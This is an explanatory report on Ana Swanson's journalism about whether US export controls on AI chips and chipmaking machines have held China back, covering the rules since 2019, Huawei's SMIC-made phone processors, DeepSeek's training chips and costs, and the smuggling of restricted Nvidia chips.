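# Ana Swanson's reporting on whether US chip controls on China work: Huawei, SMIC and DeepSeek

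## What are the chip controls, and what would count as their working?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence and the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, which are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. American officials have defended the rules mainly on military grounds. Chip companies and many researchers doubt that the rules hold China back for long, or think they cost American firms too much.

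Ana Swanson has followed this argument for The New York Times, where she covers trade and international economics from Washington. She previously spent eight years in China learning Mandarin and writing about business, and edited the Shanghai magazine China Economic Review from 2011 to 2013, as Roush reported in *NYTimes hires Swanson to cover trade* (2017). She then took a master's degree at Johns Hopkins and covered trade and the Federal Reserve for The Washington Post. The Japan Times' author page *Ana Swanson* includes her articles on the chip limits that Washington was about to announce in October 2022, the machines that print circuits (2023), smugglers and front companies (2024), and the waning influence of China hawks under President Trump (2025). As a news reporter, she sets out evidence and the arguments of officials, companies and critics, and does not campaign for a policy. A claim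 in one of her articles may be her own finding or the opinion of someone she quotes, and the two deserve different weight.

### Chips, foundries and machines

An AI chip performs a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. Developers need this capacity, called compute, to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data, and to run the finished model each time someone uses it. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips, including the A100 and the newer H100. Developers wire thousands of them together, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor that feeds it data, also matters.

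Nvidia designs its chips but has a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, manufacture them. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's largest is SMIC. Foundries name each generation of manufacturing, or node, by a length, such as 14, 7 or 5 nanometres, though the figure is now more of a label than a measurement. A smaller number means a newer generation with more densely packed circuits, which can do more calculation with the same area of silicon and the same electricity.

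To make a chip, a foundry coats a silicon wafer with thin films, prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), etches away the unwanted material, and repeats the cycle many times. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which China cannot buy. A foundry with only DUV machines can still print finer circuits by exposing one layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. Errors lower the yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large chips, a yield of 90 per cent gives 54 good ones and 30 per cent gives 18, so each good chip costs three times as much at the lower yield.

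A handful of companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make the most important chipmaking machines, which gives Washington leverage as long as its allies cooperate. Blocking the sale of a machine has a larger effect than blocking the sale of a chip, because it denies China every chip the machine would have produced.

### The rules from 2019 to May 2025

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited an indictment that accused Huawei of evading US sanctions on Iran. AI was not among the official reasons. The Bureau wanted to review shipments to the company in advance and would normally refuse them. It also listed 68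 foreign affiliates, in case Huawei used them to get round the rule.

The listing achieved much less than officials had promised. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for The Wire China in 2025. They quote Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who called the experience humbling. Suppliers reasoned that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. Huawei kept designing chips with American software and paying foreign foundries to make them on American machines.

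In May 2020 the department targeted that route with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. TSMC now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed, even though TSMC made them outside the United States. The aim, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, was to stop Huawei from using American technology to undermine the earlier listing. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, complained of Huawei's "indigenization effort", which he said still depended on US technology. The same administration also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales of the most advanced machines made by ASML, a lithography company based in the Netherlands.

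Until 2022, the rules had targeted particular companies. That year the Biden administration wrote rules for China as a whole, with a bigger aim. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

The controls followed three weeks later, on 7 October 2022. Exporters now needed a licence to sell China the top AI chips, including the A100 and H100. They also needed one to supply any factory in China making logic chips with modern transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with similar thresholds for memory chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security would by default refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories. Americans also needed a licence to help any factory making such chips. The stated purpose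 in the Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) is to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military uses, from weapons design to faster battlefield decisions. According to Berman and Chen, officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the H100. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to adopt their own controls, though these stayed looser.

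The 2022 rule identified restricted chips partly by the speed of their link to other chips, so within months Nvidia slowed that link and sold China two modified versions, the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the definition. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old limit on calculating performance or a new limit on performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. The density limit makes it harder to avoid the controls by using several smaller chips. The licence requirement was also extended to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives the aim as closing loopholes and keeping the 2022 controls effective. Nvidia responded with another weakened chip, the H20.

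The next big package, on 2 December 2024, mostly targeted manufacturing. It covered 24 more types of chipmaking machine, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, and added 140 names to the Entity List. This time the government stated two objectives, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024): to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair its development of its own chip industry.

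In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the chip controls to most of the world. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, as it became known, the United States and 18 close partners would trade chips freely, most other countries would receive chips up to a cap, and China would stay shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the internal numbers) of the most powerful closed AI models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from hostile actors while sharing it with trusted partners. Officials also worried that China was getting chips through third countries.

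The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The older controls on China stayed in force, and on the same day the Bureau warned companies about the risks of using Ascend chips, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's.

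By then people disagreed about what the controls were for. That same month Washington restricted sales to China of software for designing chips, after Beijing had held back rare earths, and it lifted the restriction in July when Beijing relented. Later decisions allowed Nvidia to sell to China again. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, told Berman and Chen that the military rationale was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition. Biden's officials reject that. If Ball is right, a control may have worked if the government traded it away for rare earths, but keeping chips from the Chinese army may not be enough to count as success.

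### Four tests

None of the stated aims includes a number, so no one could say when "as large of a lead as possible" had been met or missed. People who say the controls do or don't work therefore use their own standard, often without stating it. Four standards are common: whether China is denied the item; how many it can make or buy, and at what cost; how many years it trails the leaders; and how good its AI models are.

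Denial is the narrowest test. The 2019 listing largely failed it, because Huawei's foreign suppliers kept shipping. Even a rule without loopholes may deny little if the government grants licences freely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites reports that between November 2020 and April 2021 the Bureau approved exports worth more than $100 billion to Huawei and SMIC, both on the Entity List. According to the same report, American sales of chipmaking machines to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.2 billion in 2024. The fall is only limited evidence of denial, because most of 2022 had passed before the October rule existed, and the figures leave out what American companies sold to China through other countries.

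Few controls deny an item altogether, so how much China can get, and at what cost, is usually a better measure than whether it can get any. A smuggler who brings in a thousand chips has beaten the rule, but a developer who needs a hundred thousand is still short. A foundry that can make an advanced chip only at low yield, on machines it cannot replace, is similarly limited. Raw sales figures are misleading because they don't show how much Chinese companies would have bought had they been free to buy the H100. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to Berman and Chen, but those years were the start of a worldwide rush for AI chips, and China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

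Officials tend to measure success by how many years China trails the United States. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* quotes Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, arguing that the controls were working because Huawei's new phone chip was "years behind" American ones. But China was also years behind before the controls, so the gap alone doesn't show whether they worked. If China trails by five years today, the controls have added two years if it would otherwise have trailed by three, and nothing if it would have trailed by five anyway.

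The quality of Chinese AI models is the measure closest to the 2024 objectives, but also the furthest from what the rules control. It depends on compute, but also on data, developers' skill and how efficiently they use their chips. The effect of a rule can also be delayed, because companies can train models for years on chips they bought before it took effect. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models drew wide attention in January 2025, used the H800, which Nvidia designed to be legal to sell to China under the 2022 rule.

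All four tests thus need an estimate of what would have happened without the controls, and that estimate is missing. The two arguments that run through the debate need it too. The delay argument is that the controls slow China's AI and chipmaking even if they do not stop them. The self-reliance argument is that the controls push China to build its own chips and so weaken American influence over it. Chinese spending on domestic chips since 2022 does not settle the self-reliance argument, because Beijing had already set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Settling it would require measuring the extra effort that the controls provoked, which is much harder than measuring spending.

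The two arguments can both be right. Controls on Nvidia's chips may leave Chinese developers short of compute for several years while giving Huawei customers that it could not otherwise have won. Whether that counts as working depends on how someone weighs the Bureau's two objectives of 2024, and on whether they count costs at home. Klumpp and Hensing, in *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (2024), concluded that the Biden measures extended the American lead, at very great expense. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* gives a more mixed picture, since American firms that lose Chinese customers also lose money for research.

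Economists can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a rule by comparing the goods it covers with similar goods it leaves out. Advanced AI chips have no comparable uncontrolled product, so estimates rely on company records, China's own plans and judgement about earlier trends. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* similarly cautions against drawing conclusions from anecdotes. A control's effect depends on how complex the technology is, how far the target country has already advanced, and how well the government designs and enforces the rule.

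A single phone or model is an anecdote of this kind. It proves that somebody in China could make it at least once, but it does not show the yield, the cost, how many more could be made, or when the maker acquired the machines and chips it used. Huawei's 2023 phone, the Mate 60 Pro, contained a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, and many people took it as proof that the October 2022 rules had failed. But those rules could not have prevented SMIC from reaching 7 nanometres, because an analyst firm had reported in July 2022 that it had already done so, as an article in War on the Rocks points out.

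## What did Huawei's 2023 phone show?

On 29 August 2023, Huawei quietly released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, while Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary responsible for the chip controls, was visiting China. Swanson covered the phone for The New York Times in September. RealClearMarkets carried a link titled *Huawei Fires The Latest Shot In The China-US Tech War*, with a one-line summary that probably comes from her article, although neither her name nor the newspaper's appears on it. According to the summary, the timing of the release is a sign that the technology conflict between the two countries is "alive and well". This is a political point and leaves open whether the controls had failed.

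Chinese state television exploited the timing by posting an altered video in which Raimondo appeared to advertise the phone, according to The Independent's *China uses bizarre memes of US commerce boss to plug new phone*. But Huawei may not have planned the timing. Toh's *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones* quotes analysts at Eurasia Group, a consultancy, who thought Huawei was trying to win customers before Apple launched the iPhone 15.

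In late 2018 Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors, which TSMC made for both. Then the foreign direct product rule cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019 but hoped to sell only 30 million in 2023, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. It could still buy phone processors from the American company Qualcomm, but only versions without 5G.

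TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart the Mate 60 Pro to find out which chips it held and who made them. The main processor was the Kirin 9000s, a 7-nanometre chip that Huawei had designed, with the 5G modem on the same piece of silicon. Features on the silicon indicated that SMIC had manufactured it, using a version of its 7-nanometre process that it calls N+2. TechInsights also found two chips from SK Hynix, a South Korean company that said it no longer did business with Huawei and was investigating how the chips got there.

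Huawei's 2023 processor was a step back in one respect, because it was made on an older node than the company's last flagship processor from TSMC, the Kirin 9000 of 2020. The Kirin 9000 was a 5-nanometre chip, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown by STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV

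A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure, measured from the middle of one line to the middle of the next. The densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip need lines about half as far apart. One solution is to split the pattern: the foundry prints every other line, etches those lines, coats the wafer again and prints the rest in the gaps. For the tightest layers, foundries use a method that gets two lines out of each printed one. Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, describes its main steps:

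1. The machine prints widely spaced lines in a temporary material.
2. The foundry covers them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
3. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls of film now stand where each line was, so there are twice as many lines at half the spacing.
4. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the pattern into the layer below.

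Doing this twice gives four lines for each printed one. STEEL Team and colleagues infer that SMIC's newer process starts with lines printed 128 nanometres apart and produces lines 32 nanometres apart. The foundry then needs more exposures to cut the long lines into separate pieces.

Each extra exposure slows production and must line up with the patterns already on the wafer to within a few nanometres. If it doesn't, a wire may touch its neighbour or miss its connection, and the chip fails. The method was not new in 2023, since TSMC had mass-produced 7-nanometre chips without EUV by 2018. Analysts doubted that SMIC could make such chips cheaply and in large numbers.

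A lower yield makes each working chip more expensive. In an invented example, processing a wafer costs $10,000 and the wafer has room for 500 phone chips. At a yield of 90 per cent, 450 chips work and each costs about $22. At 50 per cent, 250 work and each costs $40. If the extra exposures also raise the cost of the wafer to $13,000, each working chip at the lower yield costs $52.

Low yield is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone processors because AI chips are much larger. Suppose defects fall at random and half of all patches of silicon the size of a phone processor have none. A chip four times as large then has about a 6 per cent chance of having no defects, because all four of its patches must be clean. Designers can improve those odds by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Even so, a foundry that can make enough chips for phones may not be able to make enough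 for data centres.

SMIC does not publish its yield, and outside estimates for 2023 vary widely. Industry sources told CSIS that it was roughly 50 per cent, compared with the 76 per cent TSMC had reached in early 7-nanometre production in 2017. A shorter CSIS paper, *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, suggests that it could be as low as 15 per cent. At that yield, each working chip from the hypothetical $10,000 wafer would cost $133.

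Even a very poor yield need not stop production if the state is willing to cover the losses. Lim (2023), in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*, reports that Kirk Yang, a technology analyst, thought SMIC was probably losing money on every chip. But the longer CSIS paper estimates that $4.2 billion a year would buy 35,000 seven-nanometre wafers a month at the price Apple had paid TSMC, and Beijing was then preparing a new $40 billion chip fund.

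### What Raimondo and her critics made of it

On 19 September 2023, Raimondo told a House hearing that she was "upset" by the phone's launch. She said the only good news was that the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". In early October she told a Senate committee that reports about the phone were "incredibly disturbing" and that her department needed "different tools" to enforce the controls. By April 2024 she was more confident. She told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States", and she took the gap as a sign that the controls were succeeding (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei’s 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is ‘years behind what we have’*).

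All three statements could be true at once. China could have made a chip that Washington wanted to deny it, but in small numbers and years after everyone else. However, Raimondo had changed the test from how many chips China could make to how far behind it was. Her September statement was also weak evidence, because the phone had been on sale for only three weeks.

Rubio (2023), then a Republican senator, wrote to Raimondo on 14 September that the phone showed the "woeful inadequacy" of the administration's restrictions. He wanted her to revoke every remaining licence to supply Huawei, apply the foreign direct product rule to SMIC, and put Huawei's other main Chinese suppliers on the Entity List. He argued that stricter controls would have prevented the phone, but acknowledged that Huawei and SMIC might have relied on an uneconomical process, or on stockpiled or smuggled chips.

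The history of SMIC's listing supports much of Rubio's complaint. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it promised to refuse items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Hardly any machines are used only for those chips. Industry sources told CSIS that a factory moving from 14 to 7 nanometres can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its equipment. Suppliers truthfully said in their applications that their machines had other uses, and the department often approved them. The rule also did not cover machines that American companies built in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, a gap that Rubio's proposal for SMIC would have narrowed.

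Chinese state media claimed that the phone "shows how ineffective Washington's tech sanctions have been". The longer CSIS paper objects that a phone can prove that the controls have not achieved everything officials wanted, but not that they are useless.

CSIS still criticises the October 2022 rules. SMIC had reached 7 nanometres before them, but officials hoped that cutting off spare parts, maintenance and advice would force Chinese factories to close their advanced production lines or convert them to older chips. Instead, SMIC improved. Its earlier 7-nanometre chips were for mining cryptocurrency, and were easier to make than a phone processor because they lacked its dense memory. But SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, and it could buy machines from Japan and the Netherlands almost freely until July and September 2023, when those countries' own controls took effect.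 The phone was therefore a test of the American rules without the allies' controls.

### What the later phones add

Huawei has since released several more flagship phones. The Mate 40, which introduced the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, is included here for comparison.

| Phone | Released | Processor | Foundry and process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 40 | October 2020 | Kirin 9000 | TSMC, 5 nanometres |
| Mate 60 Pro | August 2023 | Kirin 9000s | SMIC N+2, 7 nanometres |
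| Pura 70 | April 2024 | Kirin 9010 | SMIC N+2, 7 nanometres |
| Mate 70 | November 2024 | Kirin 9020 | SMIC N+2, 7 nanometres |
| Mate 80 series | November 2025 | Kirin 9030 | SMIC N+3, improved 7 nanometres |
| Mate 90 Pro Max | October 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro | Two stacked chips, probably SMIC N+3 and N+2 |

Raimondo's doubts about production at scale soon looked out of date, at least for phones. The Pura 70 ran on a version of the same chip, and BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s New Phone Sports Latest Version of Made-in-China Chip* treats this as evidence that Huawei could sustain production. Figures from 2023 also suggested that it could. One industry source told CSIS that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers a month at its two most advanced factories and was using about a third of that capacity for 7-nanometre chips. At 550 phone chips per wafer and a 50 per cent yield, that makes about 38 million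 working chips a year. Huawei needed about 20 million in 2023, though it hoped to sell 60 million phones the next year.

The claim that China had freed itself from American technology also held up poorly. Koc and Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC had made the Mate 60 Pro's processor on machines from two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and from the Dutch company ASML. Their sources were anonymous, but the report is consistent with what industry experts had told CSIS, which is that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced machine a 7-nanometre factory needs. Some of the sources also said SMIC got the American machines before the October 2022 ban. If so, the phone is evidence that Washington acted late, but it is little evidence of whether the ban has stopped sales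 since.

It is less clear whose software Huawei used to design the chip. CSIS's industry sources thought it was most likely a pirated American program. STEEL Team and colleagues believe Huawei had Chinese design tools by then.

Raimondo's claim that China was years behind has held up best. SMIC used N+2 for Huawei's flagships for more than two years, and its successor, N+3, reached customers only at the end of 2025. N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than N6, TSMC's improved 7-nanometre process, which uses EUV. So the shorter CSIS paper was too pessimistic about SMIC when it predicted in 2023 that the lack of EUV would put "a hard stop" on progress beyond 7 nanometres. But TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 is still "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

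The shorter CSIS paper put SMIC four to five years behind TSMC in 2023. TSMC was making 5-nanometre chips for Huawei in 2020, and SMIC still could not match them at the end of 2025, so the lag had not shrunk and had probably grown a little. In use, Huawei's chips are further behind than their transistor density suggests. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work than Huawei's fastest core on one common measure, and it draws 1 watt while Huawei's draws 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs and part from SMIC's process.

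Huawei's lag is fairly clearly due to the controls. The company was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process, and it would very probably have kept buying TSMC's newest chips if the 2020 rule had not stopped it. The evidence that controls also held back SMIC is a little weaker but still good. ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China before the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence. Both measures date from the first Trump administration, so much of the gap Raimondo cited in defending Biden's controls came from decisions made before Biden took office.

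The Mate 90 Pro Max complicates the comparison, because Huawei now gains density by stacking one piece of silicon on another. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes photographs of the phone's processor that show two pieces of equal size, one for calculation and one for memory. Huawei gives the chip an "equivalent" density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million for its predecessor. The new figure counts both layers over the same area, so it can't be compared with a foundry's figure for a single layer. The research firm Bernstein estimates that stacking has cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. That estimate is for the finished processor, so SMIC's manufacturing could stay just as far behind while Huawei's phones catch up.

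Making enough chips may again be difficult. Only the most expensive Mate 90 models have the stacked chip, and a commentator cited by IT之家 suspects that too many fail when the two layers are joined. The ordinary Mate 90 uses the Kirin 9030, according to Chu (2026) in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, a state-run Global Times article that presents the launch as further progress against American controls. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, was more guarded before the launch and said that the company still faces constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Huawei also says that the new chip has no American-made components, according to Amir (2026) in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*, but SMIC could still have made it on American machines.

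## What did DeepSeek show about China's access to American chips?

Huawei's phones showed what Chinese factories could make, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its models on American chips. Its success therefore raised the question of whether Washington had kept those chips out of China. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. The company claimed to have used far fewer chips than its American rivals, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply.

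Swanson and her colleague Meaghan Tobin gave their own mixed assessment in a New York Times article headed "Do DeepSeek's A.I. Advances Mean U.S. Tech Controls Have Failed?", which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* They wrote that the controls seemed to have made Chinese developers more inventive, but had also "clearly held back" China's progress in AI.

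### The chips DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia modified for China. According to Swanson and Tobin, these gave Chinese companies practically the same results as the banned chips, and companies stockpiled them in the year or so before the government banned them too. How DeepSeek got its H800s is unclear, but it could have bought them legally in late 2022 or during most of 2023.

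Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the research organisation RAND, told the two reporters that a faster ban would have made V3 harder to build. "You can't control what's already there," he said. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write that the Commerce Department realised its mistake a month after the 2022 rules came out. V3 is therefore good evidence that Washington drew the first rule badly and took a year to fix it, but weaker evidence about what a tighter rule could do.

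DeepSeek also had older chips, bought by High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later set it up. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that High-Flyer was one of a handful of Chinese companies with at least 10,000 A100s by 2021, when no export control covered them. Developers make many trial runs before a final one, and Lin and Heim think this early supply may explain some of DeepSeek's efficiency.

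Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, made a much larger claim, telling The New York Times that DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 H100s, "which they obviously can't talk about". His figure is still unproven. Swanson and Tobin give no evidence for it, and they write that there is no evidence that DeepSeek used smuggled chips.

In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, Will DePue describes how to infer from a model's published weights which type of chip was used in training. Training starts from random-looking numbers whose pattern depends partly on the chip that generated them, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished model. V3 matches Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 but also the banned H100 and H200. The method cannot tell these chips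 apart, so it does not settle which of them DeepSeek used.

DePue's method matches DeepSeek's V4 models of April 2026 to Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a licence, and DePue knows of none. His method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, so DeepSeek very probably had access to Blackwell chips by 2026. But the chips may have been outside China, where Chinese companies could often rent them legally.

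### What the training run took

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of the run in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
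| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s. Dividing 2,788,000 chip-hours by 2,048 gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

The $5.6 million is only the cost of repeating that run once it is known to work. DeepSeek says it left out earlier research and trial experiments, and the figure also excludes salaries and the development of R1. The total is based on an assumed rental price of $2, so it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its chips.

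In that narrow sense, the figure is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. DePue's arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips. Both estimates rely on DeepSeek's own statement of how much text it used. Neither estimate covers other chips the company may have owned, so the training figure would stand whether or not Wang is right about the 50,000 H100s.

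Swanson and Tobin compare DeepSeek's 2,000 or so chips with the 16,000 or more that most top companies had used. Chip-hours are a better measure because they also count how long the chips ran. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality than DeepSeek's V3, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many as V3 took.

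Most of that difference comes from the design of the two models. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for each token. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or internal numbers, at a time. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many.

Lin and Heim suggest that if the government had banned the H800 at once, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which calculates 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. They treat the H800 as equal to the H100. Training V3 would then have taken 2,788,000 × 6.7, or about 18.7 million chip-hours, which is about 380 days on 2,048 H20s.

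This estimate assumes that only calculation speed limits training. But training also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The H20's memory is fast, so the real slowdown might have been smaller. A run of more than a year would also have given hardware more time to fail.

DeepSeek could also have finished the run in the same 57 days by using more chips, about 13,700 H20s. The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that China legally imported H20s equal in compute to about 220,000 H100s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. At 6.7 H20s per H100, that is almost 1.5 million H20s, of which V3 would have needed less than 1 per cent. An earlier ban on the H800 would have made V3 slower or more expensive to train, but probably would not have prevented its training.

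### Did scarcity help or hurt?

Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, told Swanson and Tobin that most companies had improved their models by using ever more compute and data. He said Chinese developers were "forced" to find out whether they could get "good enough performance with lower training costs and less compute".

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further, arguing that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently, but DeepSeek's engineers could not improve their model just by buying more. On this view, once China makes leading chips of its own, it will have both the compute and the efficient methods.

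Lin and Heim reply that efficiency was improving anyway. For 12 years, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, and American companies also work to reduce it. Scarcity also holds developers back, because with fewer chips they can try fewer ideas. They argue that if having little compute produced better research, startups with few chips would lead the field.

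V3's design mostly supports Lin and Heim. Its largest saving comes from the mixture of experts, and DeepSeek's engineers cite a 2021 version of that technique, which predates the chip controls. They also wrote their own software to keep the chips calculating while data moves between them, which avoids most of the delay. That is a natural response to a chip whose links Nvidia had deliberately slowed. The controls may well have prompted some of DeepSeek's ingenuity, though not most of its savings.

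Developers outside China can also use the methods DeepSeek published. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, told Swanson and Tobin that DeepSeek's openness would make AI cheaper for everyone, from small American businesses to "North Korean hackers and Russia's military". American developers can apply the same methods to hundreds of thousands of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) compares this to a trick that makes cars go ten times farther on the same petrol, which would make large oil reserves more valuable.

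The best support for the claim that the controls "clearly" held China back is Liang's statement that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He would gain if Washington relaxed the rules, but his complaint fits the arithmetic. Still, "clearly" is a strong word, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with as many H100s as it wanted.

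The Foundation for American Innovation also argued that January 2025 was too early to judge. It said the rules had taken full effect only in October 2023 and would hurt more as Nvidia's chips improved and China's stockpiles aged. This argument was reasonable then but becomes less convincing each year. DePue's findings suggest that by 2026 some Chinese developers were not relying on old stock at all.

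### Washington looks for gaps

On 27 January 2025 Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries", as the law firm Mintz (2025) recorded. A week earlier, on his first day in office, he had ordered officials to "identify and eliminate loopholes in existing export controls", so that order was not a response to the panic over DeepSeek.

Commentators drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek. Brookings wanted the government to invest at home and regulate AI lightly, and warned that broad controls cost American companies sales. RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation blamed gaps in the rules and wanted Washington to close them. Both asked for a ban on the H20 and more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Foundation also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting banned chips over the internet. A bill that would have let the government stop these rentals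 passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, The New York Times reported that week that the administration was also considering penalties to stop DeepSeek from buying American technology. The House committee on China sent Nvidia a formal letter. Other members of Congress have since proposed tracking AI chips, reviewing licences to sell them to China, and making allies match American controls.

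Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the US government nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List for helping China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### The trade in banned chips

Swanson had reported on one of these gaps before DeepSeek became famous. In August, *With Smugglers and Front Companies, China Is Skirting American A.I. Bans* (Swanson and Fu, 2024) described an electronics market in Shenzhen where vendors openly offered restricted Nvidia chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Another showed a message arranging delivery of servers with more than 2,000 advanced chips for $103 million. Representatives of 11 companies said they had sold or transported banned chips, and The New York Times found dozens more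 companies offering them online.

C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit trade, searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents for the investigation and identified 12 organisations affiliated with the Chinese state that had bought restricted chips. Some of these organisations were on the Entity List. Swanson and Fu also found university studies in which Nvidia chips and other American technology had aided research on nuclear weapons and torpedoes.

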